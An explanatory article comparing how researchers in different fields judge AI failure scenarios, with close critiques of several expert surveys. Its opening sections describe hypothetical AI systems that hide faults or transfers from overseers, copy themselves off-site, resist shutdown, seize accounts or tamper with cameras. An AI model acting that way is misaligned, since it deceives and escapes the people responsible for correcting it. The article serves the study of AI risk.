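# How disciplinary background shapes which AI failure scenarios researchers find plausible

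## What a failure scenario is and how belief in one is measured

Researchers in machine learning, computer security, philosophy, governance and AI alignment (the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend) have all described ways AI could cause serious harm. They disagree about which of these descriptions to believe, and some of the disagreement seems to be between fields.

Researchers argue over failure scenarios such as the following. A company trains an AI system to run its data centres and scores it on how rarely they go down. Repairs count against the score, so the system conceals faults from the engineers. Later it copies itself to machines outside the company and keeps running after the engineers order a shutdown. One competent researcher may call this science fiction, while another calls it the default outcome, meaning what a capable enough system will do unless somebody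 finds a way to prevent it.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, who puts it at effectively zero. Both are computer scientists, so discipline alone does not determine a person's estimate. One AI researcher surveyed in the summer of 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) disclaimed any worry about a "HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario", referring to the murderous computers in two famous films. Another complained that people treat AI "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

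A failure scenario, or failure story, is a causal account of how an AI system, or people's use of one, leads to serious harm. A person's plausibility judgement is how far they believe the account could come true. A reader can reject the account at any link in the causal chain. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a typical chain: a hazard involving AI has real effects, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, the damage reaches the scale of a civilisation, and recovery fails. They argue that each link needs its own support and that evidence for one does not carry over to the rest. Two sceptics can therefore call the same story implausible for very different reasons. In the data-centre story, one may doubt that training would ever produce a system that conceals faults, while another may accept the concealment and doubt only that engineers with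 access to the power supply would fail to turn the system off.

### How a plausible story can sink a proposal

Some alignment researchers decide which ideas to pursue by judging whether a failure scenario is plausible. In *My research methodology* (2021), for example, Paul Christiano describes alternating between two steps. He thinks of a method for training an AI system, then tries to tell a story in which that method produces a system that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it, which he calls egregious misalignment. If he can tell any plausible story of this sort, he rules the method out and looks for another.

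One of his examples starts from human feedback. An AI system learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after each action it might take. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and the system then searches for plans whose videos would earn high ratings. The failure story goes as follows:

1. The system's model of the world becomes better than the raters' own understanding.
2. Some plans gain influence in ways that the model represents but that no rater could see in a video.
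3. With that influence it is possible to tamper with the cameras, so that they show a convincing fiction.
4. The fiction can look better than any future that could really happen, so the search settles on a plan that produces it.

Christiano thinks something like this is fairly likely eventually, though far from certain. His verdict on the method does not depend on that estimate, only on the story being consistent with what he knows about the world.

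The standard is low, but a story can still fail to meet it. For a different training method, Christiano imagined a system that predicts everything by simulating the world at the level of atoms. The story failed because such a system would have to simulate in full detail the computer it runs on. He then revised the story so that the system uses a coarser but still alien model, judged that this could probably happen, and went back to looking for a better method.

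Christiano sets the bar there because finding one story of failure is often quicker than working out how a method behaves in practice, and because a method for which no such story can be found should work whatever the facts about neural networks turn out to be. In 2021 he gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding such a method. He also grants that real networks would not learn models as simple as those in his stories. An engineer who takes "plausible" to mean "likely in the systems I build" will therefore find the camera story far-fetched, but need not dispute anything Christiano claims for it.

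### Three kinds of scenario

Failure scenarios differ in where the harm starts, and researchers commonly sort them accordingly.

In a **loss-of-control scenario**, AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend and can no longer correct. The data-centre story is one example. In another, a system that manages a company's investments starts hiding transfers from its supervisors because they often interrupt profitable trades. When the supervisors try to withdraw its permissions, they find that it has already gained control of other accounts.

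In a **misuse scenario**, people deliberately use AI to cause harm. For example, a small group with some training in biology uses an AI model to help make a pathogen they could not have made without it. The model does exactly what they ask, and they release the pathogen.

In a **structural scenario**, harm builds up through institutions, markets or dependence on AI, without an attacker or any single system failing. For example, banks, hospitals and ministries might hand more and more decisions to AI systems because competitors that do so are faster and cheaper. Twenty years later the institutions still function, but the people nominally in charge can't understand the decisions or take back control of them.

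Categories of failure scenario overlap, so a researcher's apparent belief in "misuse" can depend on how someone else drew up the list of risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 risks in a Delphi study, a procedure in which experts give ratings, read one another's reasons and may revise. The list has one entry for people using AI to build weapons or mount cyberattacks and another for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, whether the harm comes through misuse, misaligned goals or accident. Saeri and colleagues concede that an AI system that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both.

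Many loss-of-control scenarios rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation or gaining resources. For example, people who want to open a bakery, sail round the world or pay for a parent's care might all start by saving money and looking after their health, because these are useful for almost any goal. By the same reasoning, an AI system with a harmless task might avoid shutdown because it cannot complete the task once it is off. In Sienicki and Sienicki's conditional version of the claim, resources and continued operation could become useful to a system in this way, depending on its objective and the constraints around it, but it does not follow that every capable system must seek power. Philosophers disagree about how much the argument shows.

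### Four measures of belief

Surveys of researchers use four main measures, and the results are not interchangeable.

The best-known measure is **the probability of a catastrophe**. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) collected predictions from 2,778 researchers in 2023, including the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Sienicki and Sienicki point out that disempowerment is compatible with survival and even with prosperity, so a respondent who thinks extinction nearly impossible could still give a high figure. Saeri and colleagues set a far lower threshold of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm, within five years. One person could consistently answer 1% to the first question and 20% to the second.

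The numbers also may not express settled beliefs. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues that machine-learning researchers will give a figure when surveyed, but that it does not represent "their" probability. The commenter offers no data, but the worry is reasonable for respondents who had never considered the question before the survey.

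The second measure is **the share of probability given to each scenario if a catastrophe happens**. Respondents suppose that AI has caused a catastrophe and divide 100 points among the possible causes. This separates which scenario people find most believable from how worried they are. It works well only if the scenarios are mutually exclusive, and the bioweapon example shows how hard that is to arrange.

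The two measures fit together by multiplication:

*probability of a catastrophe from one scenario = overall probability of a catastrophe × that scenario's share*

Three invented researchers show what follows.

| | Overall probability | Share: loss of control | Share: misuse | Share: structural | Probability of a loss-of-control catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
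| Ben | 1% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Cora | 20% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 2% |

Ana and Ben give the same shares, so a survey that collected only shares would find no difference between them, even though Ana thinks a loss-of-control catastrophe is twenty times as likely as Ben does. Ana and Cora give the same overall probability but believe in different scenarios. If Ana were an alignment theorist and Cora a governance researcher, comparing only their overall probabilities would show no disagreement between them.

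**Agreement with a statement** is the third measure. Field gave respondents nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. People find this easier than producing a probability, but the answers are harder to interpret. In Field's results, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. If the same people answered both items, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. The two views are compatible, and Ben might well hold both, but either answer alone would misclassify him. A single word can also affect the answers. One statement describes drives for self-preservation and control "spontaneously" emerging in advanced AI systems, and a researcher who expects training to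 instil such drives might disagree because of the adverb.

Lastly, researchers can **name their top worry**. O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 replies by hand, assigning each to up to three categories. Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of replies and malicious use in 10.6%. An open question avoids suggesting a scenario to respondents, but it measures priority, not belief. Ana, with her 20%, might still write "jobs" if she thinks mass unemployment is certain and close. The sorting also affects the result. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4.0% of replies and "disempowerment" another with 1.0%, so the share of researchers whose top worry resembles loss of control could be as high as about 8%, depending on which categories one counts and how much they overlap.

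### Recording a person's field, and explaining a gap

Survey teams that compare fields must also decide who belongs to which, and their methods for doing so vary as much as their methods for measuring belief. Field asked respondents what they were currently working on, which classifies them by job. Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published in leading AI venues. O'Donovan and colleagues invited people who had written preprints in four AI-related categories of the repository arXiv, a group broad enough to include social scientists who study AI; 32 of their respondents said that their job did not involve AI at all. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) let 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics choose their own primary area: 32 chose technical, 26 sociotechnical, 25 governance and 10 normative. A survey could also classify people by the subject of their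 degree.

A researcher's degree, employer, publication venue and self-description can each point to a different field. Someone with a philosophy degree, for example, may work at an AI company, publish at a machine-learning conference and call herself a governance researcher. Broad labels can also hide relevant differences. An engineer who tests content filters and a theorist who writes failure stories like Christiano's could both tick "technical" on a survey.

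If a survey finds that beliefs differ between two fields, three explanations are possible, and more than one may be true. The **knowledge explanation** is that members of the two fields have met different arguments and findings. The **framing explanation** is that they read the question differently or apply different standards of evidence. For example, one person may want an observed case where another would accept a valid argument. The **selection explanation** is that people's existing views affected which field they entered, whether they stayed in it or whether they answered the survey.

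The way a survey frames its questions can also affect who answers them. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, but he declined after reading the questions. He says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that people will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task. He objected to the framing, but his refusal also affected selection, because his answers are missing from the data. If sceptics in one field refuse more often than sceptics in another, the first field will look more worried than it is.

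## How far apart the fields are when they are compared directly

If separate surveys of engineers and philosophers get different results, the difference could come from the wording, the year or the method of recruitment as easily as from the fields themselves. Asking researchers from several fields the same questions at the same time removes much of that doubt. Bo and colleagues did this with their 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and found no clear difference between fields in how serious people thought the harms were.

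They described four harms:

- **Skill erosion:** programmers rely on AI coding assistants until they can no longer write or debug code themselves.
- **Linguistic marginalization:** AI systems work much better in dominant languages such as English, and other languages decline or disappear.
- **Biased decisions:** AI tools that learned from biased data spread inequality through courts, hospitals and hiring.
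- **Human extinction:** AI systems develop goals at odds with human values, and people lose control of the future or even die out.

Human extinction counts here as a loss-of-control scenario. The other three are closest to structural scenarios, since the harm builds up through ordinary use. The list has no misuse scenario, so the answers can't show whether fields disagree about risks such as AI-assisted bioweapons.

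Respondents rated each harm's overall risk and imminence on a five-point scale. Bo and colleagues defined overall risk as likelihood multiplied by severity, and imminence as the likelihood that the harm had already appeared.

Ratings of risk did not differ significantly by field (H = 5.00, p = .172). H measures how far apart the fields are when all the ratings are ranked together. The p-value means that if the fields did not differ, samples of this size would show a spread at least this wide about 17% of the time.

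Ratings of imminence did differ between fields (H = 11.86, p = .008). Governance researchers averaged 2.58, against 2.12 for sociotechnical researchers (who study AI with the methods of psychology and the social sciences) and 2.02 for technical researchers. The widest of these gaps, about half a point, is modest. Across all respondents, the gap in imminence between biased decisions (3.07) and human extinction (1.26) was about three times as large. Bo and colleagues do not say whether the averages are on a scale of 1 to 5 or 0 to 4, so the gaps are easier to interpret than the levels.

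When the harms were tested one at a time, only linguistic marginalization showed a significant difference in imminence, with governance researchers at 2.48 and technical researchers at 1.60. For human extinction, neither rating differed significantly by field. Even the linguistic result is fragile, because four harms with two ratings each make eight tests. If the fields never differed, about a third of such sets of eight would still contain a result below the usual threshold of p = .05. The overall test for linguistic marginalization was barely significant, at p = .049.

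Bo and colleagues link the higher governance ratings to the field's habit of anticipating risks before they fully materialise. This is not quite convincing, because people can anticipate a harm without thinking it has already arrived. Governance researchers may instead count early signs of a harm as the harm itself. The wording allows this, particularly for human extinction, where only an early step could "already" have happened, such as an AI system acting on a goal nobody intended.

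### Why "no significant gap" is weaker than "no gap"

A comparison of 93 people in four groups could easily miss a real disagreement. Suppose that individual ratings of a harm typically vary by about one point around their field's average. A standard comparison of 32 technical and 25 governance researchers would then miss a true gap of half a point more than half the time. Comparing the technical group with only ten normative researchers (those who work on philosophy, ethics and concepts) would miss a full-point gap about a quarter of the time. If the panel had 272 people, as in the study by Saeri and colleagues, and the same mix of fields, it could reliably detect gaps about three-fifths as large. The p-value of .172 is therefore compatible with both perfect agreement and a disagreement large enough to matter in practice.

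The positive finding on imminence has a different problem. Bo and colleagues seem to have treated each person's ratings of the four harms as four separate observations. Their test pairs every governance observation with every technical one and counts how often one side is higher. With 25 people on one side and 32 on the other, there are only 800 pairs, but they report a count of 4,554. Four ratings per person would give 100 × 128 = 12,800 pairs, which would make that count possible. If so, a governance rating is higher than a technical rating about 64% of the time, counting ties as half.

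Four ratings from one person carry less information than one rating from each of four people. If a person who thinks one harm is already here tends to think the same of the others, the p-value of .008 overstates the evidence. However, pooling mixes harms with very different averages, which adds noise and could hide a real gap. The published figures do not show which of these opposite errors is larger.

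If risk is defined as likelihood multiplied by severity, two researchers could give a scenario the same risk rating but disagree about how plausible it is. For example, a governance researcher might think biased decisions are very likely and moderately harmful, while a technical researcher thinks they are unlikely but very harmful.

Recruitment also limits how far the result generalizes to whole disciplines. Most respondents came through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, so they had already chosen to work on the dangers of AI or at least spend a few days discussing them. Only seven worked in industry. The fields overlap, since 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area. Disagreement between machine-learning practitioners and alignment theorists could not show up in the comparison because both count as "technical".

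The same respondents did disagree by field about how to study the harms. Bo and colleagues asked how useful various research methods would be for studying each harm. Some methods involved people, such as interviewing teams that had deployed powerful AI systems and seen them behave in worrying ways, while others did not, such as automated tests for signs of misaligned values. The researchers modelled the difference in usefulness ratings between the two kinds of method, with a separate baseline for each participant.

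For a serious present harm, such as biased decisions, sociotechnical researchers favoured methods involving people by 0.74 points. Technical researchers favoured them by 0.32 points less (p = .017). In the model, this preference is 0.33 points smaller for future harms. For human extinction, the model therefore implies a preference of about 0.41 points among sociotechnical researchers and only 0.09 among technical researchers. This fits only loosely with the framing explanation, on which fields apply different standards of evidence, because a person can find interviews useful for studying a risk without needing them to believe in it.

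### An older survey with a wider gap

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom gave the same short questionnaire to four groups, about 550 people in all (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Respondents had to assume that machines would at some point be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

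| Group | Replies | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 of 111 (65%) | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 (29%) | 8% |

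Weighted by the number of replies, the catastrophe estimates average about 22% in the top two groups and about 7% in the bottom two. The paper labels the pairs "theoretical" and "technical", but this threefold difference does not compare philosophers with engineers. The most worried group is the AGI one, and Müller and Bostrom write that the vast majority of its members do technical work. The philosophy conference, which came second, drew mostly theorists, many of them critical of grand claims about progress in AI. Of all the respondents, 107 gave computer science as their home discipline and only 20 gave philosophy. The paper reports the catastrophe estimates by group and not by home discipline, so we can't tell from the published averages what those 20 philosophers thought.

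The AGI group differed from the others in its research programme, since its members thought AI research should return from narrow technical problems to building general intelligence. People who hold that view may well expect such machines to be more powerful, for better or worse. The group's members gave an extremely good outcome an average probability of 28%, compared with 17% at the philosophy conference. The four groups were much closer on an "on balance bad" outcome, at between 12% and 17%, so among the bad outcomes they disagreed mainly about catastrophe.

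Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of matching humans in them. The median answer was 90% in the AGI group, 60% at the philosophy conference, 55% in the Greek association and 50% among the most-cited authors. Confidence in superintelligence could explain part of the AGI group's higher estimate of catastrophe. But it explains little of the difference between the philosophy conference and the Greek association, which gave similar medians on this question even though the conference's probability of catastrophe was three times as high. These two groups seem to have disagreed more about what superintelligent machines would do than about whether anyone would build them.

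The gap may also partly reflect who replied. Müller or both authors had organised or hosted the conferences, one of which was about the impacts and risks of AGI. The participants knew who was asking, whereas the authors assumed that most people in the other two groups had never heard of them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to take part, saying, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

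Müller and Bostrom tried to find out whether the absence of people like Dreyfus had distorted the results. They picked 28 non-respondents at random from the philosophy conference and the most-cited authors and pressed them by email to answer, and three did. Müller and Bostrom compared only these three people's forecasts of when human-level machines would arrive, and found no sign that non-respondents expected them later. Three answers are too few to settle much, and the comparison did not cover the probability of catastrophe.

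The catastrophe figures are also averages, with no published measure of spread for that question. If two of the 29 most-cited authors had answered 100% and the other 27 had answered 1%, their average would still have been about 8%, even though nobody had given an answer close to that.

### Spread within a field and the gap between fields

Two fields can have quite different averages even when a person's field is a weak predictor of what that person thinks. The following estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are invented.

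| | Individual estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Five alignment theorists | 2%, 6%, 14%, 30%, 48% | 20% |
| Five machine-learning engineers | 0%, 3%, 8%, 15%, 24% | 10% |

The two fields' estimates overlap, although the theorists as a group are twice as worried as the engineers. Two of the theorists are less worried than the average engineer, and two of the engineers are more worried than the median theorist. The theorist has the higher estimate in 16 of the 25 possible pairs of one theorist and one engineer, or 64%. Bo and colleagues found about the same figure in their pooled comparison of governance and technical researchers.

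Statisticians express this by splitting up the variance, the average squared distance from the overall average:

*total variance = average variance within fields + variance between the fields' averages*

The overall average in the example is 15%, and each field's average is 5 points away from it, so the variance between fields is 5² = 25. The variance within fields is 288 for the theorists and about 75 for the engineers, which averages to about 181. Adding the two gives a total variance of about 206, of which 12% comes from the gap between fields and 88% from disagreement within them.

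Müller and Bostrom did publish the spread for one question, which asked by what year respondents would give a 50% chance that machines could do most human professions. The four groups' average answers ranged from 2072 to 2097, while the standard deviation within each group was between 110 and 200 years. Weighted by group size, differences between the groups account for about 0.5% of the total variance. A few answers in the distant future inflate the spread, because the form accepted any year up to 5000. The medians, which are less sensitive to such answers, were also close together, between 2040 and 2050. The groups therefore differed about threefold or fourfold on catastrophe but hardly at all on dates, which is a reason to name the question when describing a gap between two fields.

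Researchers within a single field have long disagreed widely about AI risk. Müller and Bostrom quote a poll, published by the AI researcher Donald Michie in 1973, of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Among those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

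People who specialise in AI risk disagree just as much about which scenario to fear. In August 2020, the organisers of an online survey wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and to estimate the probability of each of these causes:

- A single AI system with hostile goals rapidly becomes capable of taking over the world.
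- Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and these later fail catastrophically.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
- Developments in AI make a war between humans far worse.
- People deliberately misuse AI outside such a war.
- Something else happens.

The median estimates for the five named scenarios were nearly identical, between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "something else" was 20%. But very few individual researchers thought the five scenarios about equally likely. The medians were similar because researchers who thought one scenario likely thought another unlikely. An even split would put about 17% on each of the six options, but 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one named scenario, and 64% gave 10% or less to at least three.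 Every scenario was also given a probability of 70% or more by at least one respondent.

Many respondents were also unsure of their answers. The median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die). And 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the scenario of a single hostile system since they began working in the area, so specialists' views can change after they enter the field. They may have come to doubt that scenario itself, or only to think other scenarios more likely.

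The published results combine safety and governance researchers, so they show how much views vary across the whole group but not how far apart the two fields are. The organisers also defined an AI catastrophe to include cases where people fail to use AI well and humanity falls permanently short of its potential, and it is unclear how many respondents noticed this.

### A larger panel, asked mostly about progress

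The best recent data on differences between kinds of expert come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and people in AI policy. Each group had between 57 and 96 members at recruitment. The researchers then reassigned people by their current main affiliation, so a much-cited computer scientist who now works at a leading AI company counts as industry.

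Murphy and colleagues compared all six pairs of the four groups on the 68 forecasts in the first three surveys where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. They found a significant difference in 32 of the 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the 5% threshold they used. They conclude that the type of expert does not explain the disagreement they see, and they question the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI while industry insiders are optimistic.

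The surplus of 32 significant results over the 20 expected by chance is at best weak evidence of small differences. A surplus that size would be unlikely to arise by luck if the 408 comparisons were independent, but they are far from independent. The same people answered many of the questions and often gave low, middle and high forecasts for the same quantity, so one unusual group of economists could produce many significant results. Real differences could also go undetected, since Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between subgroups have less statistical power. With about 65 people in each of two groups, a standard test would detect a gap of half a standard deviation about 80% of the time and miss most gaps much smaller than that.

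Individual members of the panel disagreed a great deal. Murphy and colleagues attributed 51% of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to the uncertainty each expert expressed about their own answer. For example, they asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, only one of which had been solved when the panel answered. A quarter of the experts put the probability below about 30% and another quarter put it above about 81%, yet the four types of expert gave broadly similar answers.

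This is good evidence that the four groups had similar expectations about AI progress in 2025, but much weaker evidence about failure scenarios. The first three surveys covered matters such as electricity use, drug discovery and self-driving taxis, and two people can agree on how capable AI will be in 2040 but disagree completely about whether it will escape human control. The panel also has no separate group for philosophers, security specialists or alignment researchers. A later round, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, included questions about the likelihood of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and of one on that scale that AI directly causes. Answers to those questions, divided by type of expert, bear far more directly on failure scenarios.

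Sorting people by opinion instead of by field produces much larger gaps. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people because they disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, a ratio of more than 160 to one. The widest ratio between Müller and Bostrom's groups was four to one.

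All the concerned participants were experts in a relevant subject, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on many topics. But the organisers chose people for their disagreement, so the ratio is weak evidence of how far the average expert differs from the average superforecaster. In the larger panel, Murphy and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and superforecasters in 69% of the forecasts about progress. Where the two groups differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts who had made predictions in 2022 were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025.

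## Whether knowing safety concepts predicts higher estimates of risk

According to the knowledge explanation, people dismiss AI failure scenarios because they have never encountered the arguments for them. If so, how much researchers have read about AI safety should matter more than their field, and those who know the arguments should be more worried. Severin Field tested this in a survey published in January 2025. He found the predicted link, but it is weak, and about seven respondents may account for most of it.

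### Who answered, and what Field asked them

Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 respondents. He estimates the response rate at about 10%, but the exact figure is unknown because some people heard about the survey in other ways. Respondents needed either a master's-level understanding of machine learning or at least a year of relevant work experience. Field grouped them into academia, industry and AI safety.

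They first rated their familiarity with eight concepts on a five-point scale, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four came from machine learning. The basic ones included logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and the harder ones included Markov random fields, which represent how uncertain quantities depend on their neighbours. The other four came from the AI safety literature.

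| Safety concept | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Methods for supervising and evaluating AI systems as they become more capable than people | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones | 21% |
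| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% |

Scalable oversight is the least self-explanatory of these. A programmer can check ten lines of code that an AI system has written, but not a million. One proposed method is to have a second AI system look for flaws and explain them, so the programmer only has to judge the explanations.

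Field misstates the figure for instrumental convergence in his abstract, where he writes that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" the concept. In his results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the remaining 16% fell in between. Most respondents therefore lacked a working knowledge of the concept, but at least 37% had heard of it, and the true share is higher if anyone among the 63% recognised the name.

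Respondents then rated nine statements from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Some were objections, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Field took these from Vael Gates's interviews with AI researchers, choosing those that seemed most popular. Another statement was about whether some AI systems might have a welfare that people should care about.

Finally, respondents read one of four short texts and rated statements again. Only 87 of the 111 finished the reading and continued to the last third of the survey.

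### The tool view and the agent view

Field concludes that AI experts cluster into two viewpoints, which he calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". He assigns three statements to the tool view:

- Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives.
- Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated.
- We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly.

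He assigns two to the agent view:

- Drives for self-preservation and control will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs.
- Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The grouping makes sense, because someone who thinks of AI as a tool has little reason to expect it to resist being shut down. But the answers could correlate without respondents falling into two camps. The same correlations would appear if people were spread evenly between the two extremes. At least a fifth of respondents also seem to have agreed with a statement from each list, both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated.

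*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which discusses how to put numbers on AI risk, reads more into Field's results than he measured. It describes his two viewpoints as polarized camps, one with a low probability of doom and the other with a high one. But Field measured agreement with statements, and a respondent could strongly agree that researchers should be concerned about a catastrophe while giving it a probability of 1%. The paper also cites Field as showing that disagreement over this probability "follows partly from" differences in exposure to safety arguments, although he found only a correlation.

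Some of the strongest correlations in the survey involve a separate question about when people should build AGI. Respondents who wanted more powerful systems as fast as possible had very different technical beliefs from those who wanted nobody to build AGI at all. Field likens this to the contrast machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt draws between engineering and philosophical approaches to AI safety. A simpler explanation is that people who think AGI could kill them are less eager for anyone to build it. If so, the preference about timing results from the belief about risk and does little to explain it.

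### How strong the link with familiarity is

Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree somewhat less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation is −.23, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship.

Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance that the two measures have in common: (−.23)² ≈ .05. Familiarity with instrumental convergence thus accounts for about 5% of the variation in how overstated people thought the risks were. Put differently, if someone picked two respondents at random, the one who knew the concept better would be the less dismissive about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. (This assumes that both measures follow a bell curve, which five-point ratings do only roughly.)

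With 111 respondents, the true correlation could also be a good deal smaller or larger. The usual method converts the correlation to a scale on which the sampling error is nearly constant, adds the margin of error there and converts back:

1. The converted value of −.23 is −.234.
2. The standard error is 1/√(111 − 3) ≈ .096.
3. The 95% interval is −.234 ± 1.96 × .096, or −.423 to −.046.
4. Converted back, this is about −.40 to −.05.

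The shared variance could therefore be as much as 16% or well under 1%.

The number of possible correlations is another reason for caution. Four safety concepts and nine statements make 36 pairs, and even if none were related, about two would fall below the usual threshold of p = .05 by chance. The correlation of −.23 has a p-value of about .015, which would not be significant after a strict correction for 36 tests. But Field found significant correlations for several pairs, and he had a reason to expect their direction.

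He also compared people who knew a concept well or fairly well with everyone else. Of those who knew scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", against 41% of the rest. This difference is intuitive, because anyone who has thought about how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors has a reason to doubt that the supervisors would notice bad behaviour in time.

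The percentages are consistent with 4 people out of 26 and 35 out of 85. With those counts, the 95% interval for the 26-point gap runs from about 8 to 43 points, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The evidence from a similar comparison for instrumental convergence is weaker. Of those who knew the concept, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the rest. With only about 24 people in the first group, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time.

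Even a strong correlation would not show that learning the concepts makes people worry. People who already worry about AI go looking for the literature, and people who work on AI safety pick up its vocabulary at work. Knowing a term is also an imperfect sign of knowing the idea. An engineer who has never come across the phrase "instrumental convergence" can still work out that a system cannot finish its task once it is switched off.

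Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the alignment literature than from disagreement with its premises. He quotes Roman Yampolskiy's point that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert. By the same reasoning, someone who builds neural networks may not be an expert on how AI systems might escape control.

But many AI researchers hold the opposite view, that worried people are the ones who lack knowledge. In the 2023 survey, whose results Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) have since published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 671 respondents said how far they thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven per cent answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent". Field's data give this view a little support, since his more concerned respondents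 were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts. The correlation is weak, though, and comes from the same small sample, so it would be just as hasty to conclude that fear of AI comes from unfamiliarity with engineering.

### What seven safety researchers could do to the result

The AI safety group probably had only seven people. This is an inference from its average ratings of the statements, which are all multiples of one seventh, rounded to two decimal places. For example, 1.57 is 11/7 and 3.71 is 26/7. Seven people giving whole-number ratings would always produce such averages. A group of 14 could produce them too, but only if its ratings for every statement added up to an even number.

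The seven safety researchers among the 111 people could have a large effect on a weak correlation because they are likely to be extreme on both measures. They almost certainly know what instrumental convergence is, and on average they firmly rejected the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose the following:

- All seven gave instrumental convergence the top familiarity rating.
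- The familiarity ratings of the whole sample match the published percentages.
- Opinions about whether the risks are overstated vary by a little over a point around each group's average.
- Among the other 104 respondents, familiarity has nothing at all to do with opinion.

The correlation across all 111 people would then still be about −.2. The seven safety researchers alone would account for most of the reported −.23, and the correlation among everyone else could be close to zero.

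The result for scalable oversight has the same weakness. Suppose all seven safety researchers knew the concept and none of them thought that people can always turn AI off. Leaving them out would raise the share who thought so among those who knew the concept from 4 out of 26 (15%) to 4 out of 19 (21%), compared with 41% among those who didn't know it. A gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten.

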